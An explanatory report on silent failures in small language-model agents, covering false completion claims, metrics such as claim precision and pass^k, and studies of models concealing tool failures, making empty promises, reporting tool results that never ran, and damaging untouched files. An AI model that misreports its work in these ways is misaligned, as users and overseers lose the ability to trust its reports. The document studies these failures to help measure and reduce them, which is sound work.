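# Silent failure in small language models on long tasks: causes and detection

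## What is a silent failure, and which models are small?

A language model is a program that continues text. A small language model is one that people can run on their own laptop, phone or graphics card. Users give these models long tasks as well as single questions, and some of the tasks end in a silent failure, which is a wrong or incomplete result that looks finished and comes with no error message or note that anything is missing.

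A bookkeeper might ask a model running on a laptop to enter 40 invoices in a spreadsheet. The model enters 37 and reports that all 40 are done. The spreadsheet opens normally and the columns add up, so the bookkeeper has no particular reason to count the rows. The error may go unnoticed until a supplier sends a reminder weeks later.

The model only reads and writes text, in units called tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces one token at a time, and each depends on the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. To use the model for bookkeeping, a developer wraps it in an ordinary program called a harness. The harness sends the model the instruction and a list of available functions. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request to run one of those functions, such as opening the seventh invoice. The harness runs the function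 and adds the result to the text, and the model then issues its next call, perhaps to add a row. A model working in this kind of loop is called an agent. With one read and one write per invoice, the job takes 80 tool calls.

The loop typically stops when the model writes a closing message instead of another call. Here that message is a completion claim, an explicit statement that the task is done. A simple harness ends the run when it receives this message, without checking the spreadsheet. But the trajectory, the full record of the instruction, calls, results and final report, contains only 37 new rows.

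Each attempt has to be checked by a grader, a program or person that decides, independently of the model's report, whether the attempt succeeded. For the invoices, a few lines of code could compare the invoice numbers in the folder with those in the sheet. Researchers' graders are mostly longer versions of this kind of check. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test built on simulated customer service, compares the shop's or airline's database at the end of a conversation with the one correct final state, and checks that the replies contain the information the customer needed. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) grades models only on the tables, scripts and reports they leave behind, not on the accompanying explanation.

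A grader's verdicts are only as reliable as the specification it checks against. If three of the 40 files were duplicates, 37 rows might be the right answer. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) reports this problem with mechanical parts that models had designed in code. An engineer who judged 81 parts without seeing the automatic verdicts disagreed with the grader on 14, and ten of those disagreements came from a single bracket whose description allowed two readings of one depth.

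### Failures with and without a warning

A silent failure produces neither an error nor a report from the model that the work is incomplete. If the program had crashed at invoice 38 of the bookkeeper's job, an error would have appeared on the screen. If the model had written that three files would not open, that would have been an honest failure. The job would still be unfinished, but the bookkeeper would know to type in those three invoices. The model does not have to claim completion for a failure to be silent, since a harness can save the spreadsheet and display it. If the model does claim completion, the silent failure is also a false success.

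*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer about a $686 refund to their card when the database has no record of one. Some transcripts are harder to classify. Advani used word patterns to classify 1,730 failed customer-service attempts by large models from eight families. In about a fifth of them (361), the closing message matched both the pattern for a claim of success and the pattern for an admission of failure, or matched neither.

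Researchers also define silent failure differently. Rodrigues and colleagues count a failure as silent only if the agent claims completion and the part is a valid solid that a program can display. If the agent claims completion but its code produces no valid part, they count the failure as loud, because anyone who opens the file will notice. They tested four models, none of them small, which wrote each part in one go without feedback. The models claimed completion on 98% of 156 attempts, and only 64% of those claims were true. They therefore falsely claimed completion on about 35% of all attempts, but the silent-failure rate was only 14.1% because the other false claims came with no valid part.

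A false success is a false claim about the agent's own recent work, whereas an ordinary factual error, such as the wrong founding year for a city, is a false claim about the outside world that comes from the model's training. Advani sees false success as related to hallucination (fluent invention), but triggered by the agent's own tool results and the state of the system it is acting on. Users can check for it somewhat more easily, since they can verify the invoice claim by counting the rows but need an outside source to verify the founding year.

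A model can report a false success without lying. It may have lost count, or it may have had the error from an unreadable file in its text and produced the usual closing sentence anyway. Something inside the model may also have registered the three missing invoices. The grader's verdict is the same in each case because it depends only on the claim and the spreadsheet. To establish deliberate deception, a researcher would need separate evidence about what the model represented when it wrote the claim.

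### Claim against outcome

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm runs 100 jobs of this sort and grades every one.

| | Result right | Result wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model claims completion | 55 | 25 (false success) | 80 |
| Model makes no claim | 5 | 15 (honest failure or crash) | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, every silent failure in this batch includes an explicit claim, so the 25 false successes are all the silent failures there are. Three rates follow:

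- The silent-failure rate is 25 out of 100 attempts, or 25%.
- Claim precision, the share of completion claims that are true, is 55 out of 80, or 69%.
- The silent share of failures is 25 out of 40, or 62.5%.

Which measure matters depends on the question. A manager who wants to know how many silent failures to expect in the next thousand jobs needs the silent-failure rate, which here implies around 250 bad spreadsheets. A bookkeeper who has just read "all done" on one job needs claim precision, which here implies a chance of a little under one in three that the message is false. A developer who wants to know whether the model reports its failures needs the silent share of failures, which counts only failed jobs.

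The rates can rank the same models differently. Suppose a strong model gets 90 of 100 jobs right and reports all 100 as complete. A weak model reports 20 as complete, gets 10 of those right, and correctly reports failure on the other 80. Both have a silent-failure rate of 10%, but 90% of the strong model's completion reports are true, compared with 50% of the weak model's. Silent failures make up all of the strong model's failures but only 11% of the weak model's, so a firm that chose by this share alone would pick the weak model, which fails 90% of jobs.

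A model can also easily get a low silent-failure rate by never saying it has finished. It then makes no false claims of success, but nobody can rely on its work being finished. The five jobs in the table that were right but unclaimed are a mild version of this problem, since somebody will probably do them again. Rodrigues and colleagues therefore report both how often a model claims completion and how often those claims are true.

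Published false-success rates also need careful reading, because they can be a share of failures or of all attempts. Advani's customer-service data contain 616 false successes, which is 36% of the failures or 6% of all 9,876 attempts.

### Success once, and success every time

A model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so it can succeed at a job on one run and fail at the same job on the next. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent has to get the same kind of request right repeatedly.

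If a task has n recorded attempts and c of them succeeded, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With several tasks, one averages the results over the tasks.

Suppose the model does the invoice job ten times and gets it right six times. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten attempts. In four of them, all three attempts are wrong, so pass@3 is 116/120, or 97%. In 20 of them, all three are right, so pass^3 is 20/120, or 17%. At k = 1, both measures are 60%.

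The 97% is of little use to a bookkeeper who has three different spreadsheets and can't tell which is correct. Pass@k describes what a user gets only when there is a reliable way to identify the correct attempt. Pass^k is a better guide for a job that repeats every month.

Pass^k can also show whether failures are concentrated in certain tasks. GPT-4o, a large model from 2024, succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks in *τ-bench* on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If it had had a 61% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time. So the model succeeded consistently on some tasks and rarely or inconsistently on others. Among models that run locally, the best configuration that García-Carrasco and colleagues tested succeeded on 98.7% of its attempts and solved 14 of 15 tasks in all five repetitions, for a pass^5 of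 about 93%.

Neither measure takes any account of the final report. An honest failure and a silent one lower the score by the same amount.

### Where the line for "small" runs

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) defines a small language model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers fast enough to be practical for one user's agent. The definition has no fixed parameter limit because hardware improves and any such number would go out of date. As a rough guide for 2025, the paper counts most models under 10 billion parameters as small. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) uses the same definition and the same rough limit for 2026.

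Memory links a model's parameter count to the devices it can run on. At the usual 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so a 9-billion-parameter model needs 18 gigabytes for its parameters alone. Quantization reduces this by storing the parameters in fewer bits. García-Carrasco and colleagues ran a 9-billion-parameter model in about 6.5 gigabytes, and also fitted models of 27 and 35 billion parameters onto a single 24-gigabyte gaming card. Whether those larger models count as small depends on whether such a card counts as a common device, so the 10-billion-parameter limit is best treated as a convention.

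### What small models can do in late 2026

Small models can do quite a lot of routine work. One developer tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on a MacBook with 36 gigabytes of memory, each with and without "thinking", the private notes a model can write before it answers. Only the smallest, with about 8 billion parameters, falls under the usual limit for a small model. On the 87 checks that all three completed, every version passed between 80 and 84. The models were almost perfect at choosing the right function to call and pulling facts out of sentences.

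Results were worse on tasks that required precision. The smallest model wrote at most three of six text-search patterns correctly, and with thinking turned off it finished three of six short agent tasks. Turning thinking on raised that to five, but cut the largest model's score on small programming tasks from ten out of ten to five. These are small samples from one machine. One of the errors is a simple example of a silent failure. The model had to fill in a form with a software package's name and version, and it put the version in the correct field but also left it attached to the name. The form was still valid because the software running the model enforces the format of the output, but not the accuracy of its contents.

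García-Carrasco and colleagues tested models on 15 data tasks, with every model at about 4 bits per parameter. A 9-billion-parameter model succeeded on 80.0% of attempts, a 4-billion model on 77.3%, and a 2-billion model on 10.7% (8 of 75). On this kind of work, the large drop in success comes below 4 billion parameters.

The gap between small models and the best large ones is clearer on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, such as training a text classifier to a given accuracy and file size. An attempt scores only if it passes every test for the task. In October 2026 Suvarna and colleagues put the best frontier systems at 87.4% and the strongest small model at 28.8%. In November the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence reported in *K2-Horizon* (2026) that its 7B model, which has 9.0 billion parameters in total, reached 44.6% and its 3.7B model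 39.7%. The 7B result narrows the gap from about 59 points to about 43. The team allowed each attempt up to 250 turns, two hours and a context window (the text a model can take into account at once) of 256,000 tokens, which is more than many home machines can handle.

Scores from different testers are only loosely comparable. Qwen3.8-27B, a borderline "small" model, scores 58.4% on the leaderboard in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), 73.0% in the model card from its maker, Qwen, and 79.8% in *K2-Horizon*. This 21.4-point spread is wider than the 16 points by which K2-Horizon's 7B model beat the earlier small-model record.

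The top scores on the benchmark are also approaching the maximum, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. On the harder version 3.0, the best models score about 34%, according to Terminal-Bench. GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion parameters, scores 5.1% on that version, compared with 67.8% on version 2.1 in Vals AI's runs.

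## How often do models report success after failing, and are smaller ones worse?

The silent-failure rate is the product of two probabilities:

P(silent failure) = P(fail) × P(claims success | fail)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the last term is the chance that a model claims success given that it has failed. In the bookkeeper's batch of 100 invoice jobs, 40 failed, and the model claimed success on 25 of those 40. The silent share of failures is therefore 25/40 = 0.625, and the formula gives 0.40 × 0.625 = 0.25. If a harness returns results without a message from the model, the same formula works with "ends as if finished" in place of "claims success".

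"Small models are worse" could mean that more of their jobs end in silent failure, or that they claim success more often when they fail. Suppose a small model fails 60% of its jobs, a large model fails 20%, and each claims success on half of its failures. The silent-failure rates are then 30% and 10%, although both models report failure equally often when they fail. If both also claim every success, a completion claim is true 57% of the time from the small model and 89% of the time from the large one. A user has reason to trust the small model's claims less, but only because it fails more. The small model would have to claim success on only one in six of its failures to match the large model's 10% silent-failure rate.

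### Failure rates rise as models shrink

Smaller models fail more often. In García-Carrasco and colleagues' data tasks, the failure rate within one model family ranged from 1% at 27 billion parameters to 89% at 2 billion.

The kind of failure also changes with model size. The 2-billion-parameter model failed 67 of 75 attempts. In 18 of those failures it produced tool calls that the harness could not read, and in another 13 it repeated calls in a loop. No larger model in the family failed in either way. Both problems stop the run, so a harness can easily report them as errors. The other 36 failures could have reached a user as finished work, so at most 48% of all attempts could have failed silently. That maximum is 23% for the 4-billion model and 20% for the 9-billion model. Most of these two models' failures were logic errors, where the program ran but its output was wrong.

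How many of these failures were silent depends on how often the model submitted the failed work. García-Carrasco and colleagues counted submissions for an older model from another family, Llama 3.1 8B. It submitted its work in 66 of 75 attempts, and one attempt passed, so at least 65 of its 74 failures (88%) ended with bad work submitted as complete. Submitting work is not quite the same as writing that a task succeeded, and a user would notice some of the malformed files on opening them. But the model could clearly operate the tools and reach the end of a task without producing the right result.

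### What large models report after failing

Most of the evidence on what models report after a failure comes from large models. Advani measured false success on two benchmarks. The first is τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, where simulated customers need help with flights, shop orders or phone service. Advani sorted the failures by word patterns, treating "successfully", for instance, as a sign of false success and "I cannot" as a sign of honest failure. A manual check of 200 classified failures agreed with the word patterns on 91.5% of them, but it excluded messages that the patterns could not classify.

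False success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47–48% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the database. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also operate the phone and see its state, so the customer can easily contradict a false claim that the connection works again. This is a plausible reason for the low figure, though Advani treats it as a hypothesis. If it is right, it supports adding independent checks. But there is only one telecom domain, with 15 false successes among 442 failures, and its tasks differ from the others in other ways too.

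False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures, the lowest share of any model. The share was 30–35% for two Claude models, 40–50% for Gemini and GLM-5, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. In Qwen's false successes, this reasoning averaged 1,274 characters, compared with 486 for other models. Advani found that Qwen mostly used it to argue that the requested action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. This is one model on one benchmark, so it shows that reasoning can fail to prevent false success, not that reasoning causes it. Silent failure rates also varied by model in the mechanical-part tests of Rodrigues and colleagues, from 8% to 21% of single attempts.

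Labels based on wording can count a truthful message as a false claim of success. An airline agent could correctly report a refund but fail the task because it didn't also change a seat, and its closing message would still match the pattern for false success. Advani's other benchmark, AppWorld, avoids this problem. Its agents carry out personal tasks in email, payment, shopping and music apps, then write "success" or "fail" in a database field. A program then tests whether the apps are in the right state. Among 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, the agent had written "success" in 1,425, or 75.8%. The share ranged from 67% for LLaMA-3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder.

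The 75.8% covers only some of the AppWorld failures. Advani left out 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without writing a status. Advani also left out two of the four agent designs, because agents built on them wrote "success" every time they finished, whichever model they used and whatever it had done. Excluding those designs was reasonable, but it shows how much the harness can affect whether a run is reported as a success.

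In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review every file in a folder, in five scenarios that fitted comfortably within each model's context window. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it, yet 67.9% of runs missed at least one file. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap.

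The smallest model in that study, Qwen3.8-27B, is well above the usual size limit for a small model. It left 57 of its 100 reviews incomplete. In 47 of those (82%), it either claimed full coverage or did not mention the gap, a rate close to the average for all 12 models. Within the Claude and GPT families, Smyth and colleagues found that more capable models were about as likely as less capable ones to misreport an incomplete review. Rates varied more between individual models, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. This is some evidence against a simple link between capability and honest reporting, but only among larger models.

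### The same failure for every model

Models are hard to compare on their own failures because they fail on different tasks. A small model fails on easy tasks that a large model gets right. In AppWorld, the share of failures reported as successes was 88% on the easiest tasks, 76% on the middle level and 70% on the hardest. If that pattern holds for small models, they would have a higher share of false successes simply because more of their failures are on easy tasks.

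One solution is to give every model the same failure and look only at its report. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 tasks. In each task, the model received a user's request and the record of a tool that had already failed, then wrote a reply. There were 20 tasks for each of five kinds of failure: an unavailable web page or other source, a missing attachment, a crash in code or a query, denied access, and out-of-date data. No model could complete any of the tasks, so P(fail) was 100% and the false-success rate was equal to P(claims success | fail).

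Six models each answered every task twice under three sets of instructions, for a total of 3,600 replies. Human annotators scored the replies without seeing which model wrote each one. They counted a reply as a false success if it claimed that an unavailable action, check or task had succeeded. For example, an agent whose test program had crashed could report the crash and suggest a fix, but saying that the tests passed counted as a false success. The annotators recorded invented details separately. They also recorded whether each reply was useful, because a model could avoid false claims by refusing every task.

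The instructions, or reporting policies, differed in how much they asked of the reply:

- The baseline asked for an accurate and helpful answer, with no mention of tool failures.
- The transparency instruction also told the model not to claim anything it had not observed or done, to disclose the limitation and to suggest a next step.
- The evidence contract required four labelled fields: STATUS, EVIDENCE, LIMITATION and NEXT ACTION.

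If an attachment does not open, a reply under the evidence contract might give the status as "not completed" and the error message as the evidence. The limitation would be that the contents are unknown, and the next action would be to upload the file again.

| False success, % of replies | Baseline | Transparency instruction | Evidence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
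| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Nemotron Super 3 (120B) | 26.5 | 20.5 | 2.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| All six | 22.8 | 9.3 | 0.8 |

Model size does not explain the order in the baseline column. Llama 3.1 8B, with 8 billion parameters, had the lowest rate, and Claude Sonnet 5, a far more capable model, had the highest. But Ministral 8B, which is about the same size as Llama, had a rate almost as high as Sonnet's. Llama may have done well because it declined more often, not because it was more careful. We can't tell from Zhu and colleagues' figures, because they report usefulness only for all six models together.

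The instructions mattered more than the choice of model. Under the evidence contract, every model's rate was at or below 2%, and the share of useful replies rose from 74.9% to 98.8%. The plain transparency instruction worked very well for Sonnet but cut Ministral's rate only from 29.5% to 19.5%, so a developer who tested it on a large model could easily overestimate its effect on a small one. The evidence contract changed the wording, rules and format together, and nobody knows which of these changes caused the improvement.

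Most of the false successes came from certain kinds of request. Zhu and colleagues divided the tasks equally among neutral requests and four kinds of pressure: urgency, an expected answer, a forced choice between given options, and a request to conceal the failure. In the first three models they tested (Sonnet, GPT-5.6 Terra and Nemotron), the baseline rate of false success was 85% on forced-choice tasks and close to zero on neutral, urgent and expected-answer tasks. Forced-choice tasks were a fifth of the set but contributed about 17 of the 28.5 percentage points in those models' average rate. Each kind of pressure had its own tasks, so part of the difference could come from the tasks themselves.

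This suggests that the answer format matters a lot. If a program asks a model to reply only "passed" or "failed", the model has no natural place to write that the test never ran. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with 11 models of 32 billion parameters and up, where strict output formats made hidden failures more common. In one of its five task types, the models had to answer a question from an attached file, but every tool for reading files was broken. GPT-4.1 did not report the problem in 27.5% of cases, and Kimi-K2 in 97.5%. A language model scored these replies, so the exact figures are less certain than the overall finding that large models often conceal failures too.

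The tasks in *Failure-Transparent Agents* are quite different from a long job on a laptop. They are synthetic, in English and mostly one step long, and the model has just seen the error when it replies. An agent that hit the same error at step 12 of 80 would have to remember it when writing its report. Because every task was blocked, the study cannot show whether the evidence contract would also make models report failure after a tool had worked. Another weakness is that Zhu and colleagues do not report a second independent scoring of the replies.

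### Promises that nothing can carry out

Some requests fail because the model has no way to do what the user asks. A user might ask a chatbot for a reminder at nine tomorrow, and the model might agree, even though it will not run again until the user sends another message. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an empty commitment. The failure is silent, much like the missing invoices, because the user leaves believing the reminder is set.

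Tang and colleagues tested four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on 293 requests for future action, including reminders, callbacks and things to remember for next time. The models had no tools and no information about when they would run, so they could not fulfil any of the requests. The only good answer was to decline, perhaps with advice on how the user could get the same result. The models failed to do this in 45.9% of replies: they made an empty promise in 37.2% and claimed to have done something that never happened, such as setting a reminder, in 8.7%.

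Here, too, the smaller models were not consistently worse. The failure rate was 35% for Qwen3.5 9B, 38% for Gemma 4 12B, 50% for Llama 3.1 8B and 60% for Ministral 3 14B, the largest of the four. Only the Qwen and Llama models fall under the usual 10-billion-parameter limit for small models.

The gap between the smaller models and a frontier model was much clearer. GPT-6.1 Sol, a large model from OpenAI, failed on 4.4% of the same requests and invented no actions in any of its 5,860 replies across the whole experiment. This is the strongest evidence among these studies that larger models report more accurately, but the comparison did not isolate the effect of size. GPT-6.1 Sol ran with a low level of reasoning, while the smaller models had reasoning turned off. It also judged every model's replies, including its own, and tended to flag too many. After correcting for these false alarms, Tang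 and colleagues estimated the four smaller models' combined failure rate at 31.5% or higher, which would still be several times GPT-6.1 Sol's rate.

The type of request also affects the figure. Just over half of the requests came from templates that the researchers wrote, because real chat logs contained almost no suitable ones. On requests from a collection of real voice-assistant commands, the four models failed 26.2% of the time. They did worst when users asked them to remember something for a later conversation, failing in 82% of replies.

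When the instructions stated that the model could not act between messages or remember past conversations, the failure rate fell from 45.9% to 25.0%. The same kind of statement made no difference when the model had a scheduling tool, where the overall failure rate was already down to 14.8%. A stricter instruction, to use the right tool or say plainly that it could not help, cut failures by 40.6 percentage points when there were no tools, but it also led models with a scheduler to decline some reminders they could have set. An automatic check that made the model rewrite faulty replies cut failures slightly more, by 42.5 points, and caused fewer of these unnecessary refusals.

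The harness, the software that runs the model and its tools, can cause an agent to report actions that never happened. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools, including four that used open-weight models from Qwen2.5-3B to Qwen2.5-14B. In 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, the agent reported results from a tool when no tool had run. The main cause was the harness. If a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same piece of text, the harness accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the call. A harness that stopped the model after the call and waited for the result would have prevented many of these false reports.

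### Small models that never reach the end

The smallest models often don't end their tasks, so they don't get to the point of claiming to have finished. *WorldBench* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 1,600 office tasks in seven languages, such as updating a spreadsheet and writing an email about it. The agent could end a task with a special command. Otherwise, the harness stopped it after 30 steps.

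The table gives results for seven of the models. The last two columns are calculated from the others. Subtracting passes from finished runs gives the number of runs that were finished but wrong, assuming every passing run ended with the finish command. If some passing runs hit the step limit instead, more of the finished runs were wrong, so the figures are minimums.

| Model | Passed | Hit the step limit | Ended with the finish command | Finished but wrong (minimum) | Share of failures finished but wrong (minimum) |
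|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | 21.5% | 58% | 35% | 14% | 17% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 23.5% | 55% | 38% | 15% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.2% | 52% | 41% | 16% | 21% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40.9% | 34% | 58% | 17% | 29% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 58.5% | 19% | 78% | 20% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 60.0% | 17% | 82% | 22% | 55% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 59.3% | 10% | 88% | 29% | 71% |

The three small models failed about three-quarters of the tasks or more, but many of those failures were visible. Gemini-3.1-Pro failed far less often, but it had usually declared the task finished when it failed. This contrast doesn't depend on the assumption behind the minimums. Even if every run that EuroLLM-9B finished was wrong, those runs would be only 45% of its failures, compared with at least 71% for Gemini.

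Ranaldi and colleagues also sorted the failures by type. The smallest models most often failed by running out of steps, while the stronger ones most often produced wrong output. Raising the step limit from 30 to 50 improved EuroLLM-9B's score on the benchmark's main measure only from 10.8% to 11.9%, because the weaker agents spent most of the extra steps rereading the same files and making useless edits.

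These visible failures are useful only if the user sees them. A harness that reached step 30, saved the spreadsheet and closed without a message would make the failure silent. The finish command is also weaker evidence of reported success than a written claim, and the study did not check what the agents told the user.

The small models did worse on another kind of silent error. The pass rates count a task as passed even if the agent also changed a file it should have left alone, such as last year's budget when the task was about this year's. The main measure does not count such runs as passes. For each of the three small models, about half of the passing runs had damaged another file in this way, compared with about one in six for Gemini-3.1-Pro. The requested file would look right, so the user would have little reason to open the others.

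### What size can and cannot predict

Smaller models fail more often on the same tasks, at least when the difference in size is large. So if a small model and a large one report the same share of their failures, the small one will produce more silent failures, and its claims of completion will be less reliable.

The evidence does not support the claim that small models are generally more likely to report success once they have failed. Tang and colleagues' comparison with GPT-6.1 Sol suggests that they are, but *WorldBench* suggests the opposite, and in *Failure-Transparent Agents* two models of about 8 billion parameters were near opposite ends of the range. A model can also be too weak to fail silently very often, because it breaks down before it finishes the task. Models of moderate ability are therefore a particular concern, because they can use the tools and finish tasks but still get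 a fair number of them wrong.

Llama 3.1 8B appears in four of these studies, and the results are very different:

- It falsely reported success in 6% of replies when the tool's error was in front of it.
- It made an empty promise or invented an action in 50% of replies to requests it could not fulfil.
- It declared the task finished in somewhere between 21% and 55% of its failures on office tasks.
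- It submitted its work in at least 88% of its failures on data tasks.

The four figures aren't estimates of the same quantity because the studies measured different things, from written claims to the use of a submit command. Still, the figures vary too widely for honest reporting to be a fixed property of the model. The lowest comes from the only test in which the model received an explicit error message describing what had gone wrong.

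Testing the effect of size would require running several models from one family in the same harness on the same tasks, then grading both the result and the model's report of it. *WorldBench* comes closest, with two Qwen-3 models. The 4-billion-parameter model ended between 19% and 50% of its failed tasks as if it had completed them, and the 32-billion-parameter model did so in at least 47% of its failed tasks. The ranges overlap slightly, and neither is based on written reports.

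For someone choosing a model to run at home, the parameter count is therefore a rough guide to how often the model will fail, but not to how often it will report success after failing. In the data tasks, one 9-billion-parameter model failed on 20% of jobs. If a model with that failure rate reported success on 6% of its failures, the user would get about one silent failure in 100 jobs. If it reported success on 88% of them, the user would get about 18.

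## Why do errors build up over many steps?

The bookkeeper's 40 invoices take 80 tool calls, and one bad call can be enough to spoil the spreadsheet. The simplest model of a long task treats every step alike. Each step has the same chance p of being right, the steps are independent of one another, and the agent never repairs an error. The chance of getting all n steps right is then

P(success) = p^n

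A 50-step task succeeds about 61% of the time at 99% accuracy per step (0.99^50), and a 20-step task succeeds about 36% of the time at 95% (0.95^20). The invoice job would succeed 45% of the time at 99% accuracy per step. To succeed 90% of the time, the model would need about 99.87% accuracy per step.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same formula gives the longest task a model can finish with a chosen chance of success s: n = ln(s)/ln(p). For a 50% chance of success, 99% accuracy per step allows about 69 steps and 99.9% allows about 690. A short test would barely show the difference, but the second model can handle jobs ten times as long. A small model that looks almost as good as a large one on single questions may therefore be much worse on an 80-step job.

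### What repair is worth

The formula treats every error as fatal, but an agent can sometimes read back a row, see a wrong amount and correct it. Suppose the model makes an error on any given step with probability e, and finds and fixes each error with probability d. A step then leaves lasting damage with probability e(1 − d), so

P(success) = (1 − e(1 − d))^n

If a model makes an error on 5% of steps and fixes none of them, it has a 36% chance of completing a 20-step task successfully. If it fixes 80% of its errors, only 1% of steps leave an unfixed error, and the chance of success rises to 82%. The error rate is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how many errors the model misses or fails to fix. Halving the error rate without any repair would raise the chance of success only to 60%.

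Small models seem to fix far fewer than 80% of their errors. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) recorded Qwen3-8B on τ²-bench and a second test of multi-turn tool use, and used a large model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to mark the errors. About 19.5% of the steps were wrong, and Qwen3-8B later recovered from 18.7% of those. With these values, the formula gives a 20-step task a 3% chance of success, compared with 1% if the model fixed none of its errors and 45% if it fixed 80%. These chances are only illustrations, since some marked errors may not ruin a task. But on τ²-bench, 96% of the runs contained at least one error, and Qwen3-8B corrected all of its errors in only 3.4% of those runs.

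### Long arithmetic with the plan supplied

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of length on a task that needs no planning. The model receives two numbers and a written procedure, and has to carry out every step in order and give the final value. For example, step 1 might be to add the two numbers, and step 2 to subtract the second number from that result. The 15 models tested ranged from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, and six had 7 billion or fewer.

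Averaged over all models and settings, the first answer was correct 63% of the time for 5-step procedures and 20% of the time for 95-step ones. Average accuracy also fell by about 24 points when steps could use any of the last seven results instead of only the latest one. Some of that drop may come from the arithmetic, because steps could use older results only in procedures that mixed all four arithmetic operations, which were harder anyway.

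The models also wrote out too few steps more often when the procedure was longer. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the share of replies with exactly the right number of steps fell by 54 percentage points between the shortest and longest procedures. Panda and colleagues counted steps by searching for the word "Step" and a number, so they would have missed steps written in another form.

The models had to put the answer between two markers, so a harness can catch a missing answer with a simple format check. The share of replies with a readable answer fell by about 25 points from the shortest to the longest procedures. Accuracy fell by 43 points over the same range, so the share of replies with readable but wrong answers, which are silent failures, must have risen by about 18 points.

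The share of extra failures that were silent differed greatly between two of the small models. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy fell by more than 55 points, but its rate of readable answers fell by only about 4 points, so nearly all of its extra failures were silent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy also fell by more than 55 points, but its rate of readable answers fell by 61 points, so a format check would have caught most of its extra failures.

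The models almost never corrected an answer once they had given it. Accuracy rose by about 0.03 percentage points when a reply counted as correct if any of its answers was right, rather than only if the first was. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the instructions asked for a single answer, and a model could have corrected itself in its working before answering.

### Why the averages do not follow the formula

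If the simple model held for these averages, a 63% success rate at 5 steps would imply an accuracy of about 91% per step. At 95 steps, the success rate would then be 0.63^19, or roughly 0.02%. The observed rate was 20%, about a thousand times higher.

The formula fails here partly because the averages combine very different cases. Suppose that 22% of the cases have an accuracy of 99.9% per step, the other 78% have 88%, and each group follows p^n exactly. At 5 steps, the overall success rate is 63%. At 95 steps, the second group almost never succeeds, but the first still succeeds 91% of the time, so the overall rate is 20%. Both overall rates match the observed averages.

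In a mixture like this, the steps are not independent. A model that gets the first five steps right is more likely to be a strong model on an easy procedure, so it is also more likely to get the next step right.

Panda and colleagues' results vary in this way. Accuracy on addition and subtraction was about 35 points higher than on multiplication and division. As the procedures grew longer, most models stayed fairly accurate on addition and subtraction, but their accuracy on multiplication, division and mixed procedures fell steeply. Two of the 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Olmo-3-7B-Think, did badly at every length, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Some errors may also not have affected the graded answer, because the grader rounded answers to three decimal places, and a long product of numbers below one rounds to zero even if the model gets a few steps wrong.

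A published average is therefore a poor predictor of how one model will do on one long job. It would make the invoice job look almost impossible for some models and far too easy for others. Testing the chosen model on the actual task at several lengths, such as 5, 20 and 40 invoices, would give a much better estimate.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Even for one model on one task, accuracy per step can change during a run. Sinha and colleagues tested this by having models keep a running total. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to the total. The main tests used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all without written reasoning.

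All the models except the two with 4 billion parameters were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a correct total fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would not have fallen that low until turn 69. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though every model had the plan and all the facts it needed.

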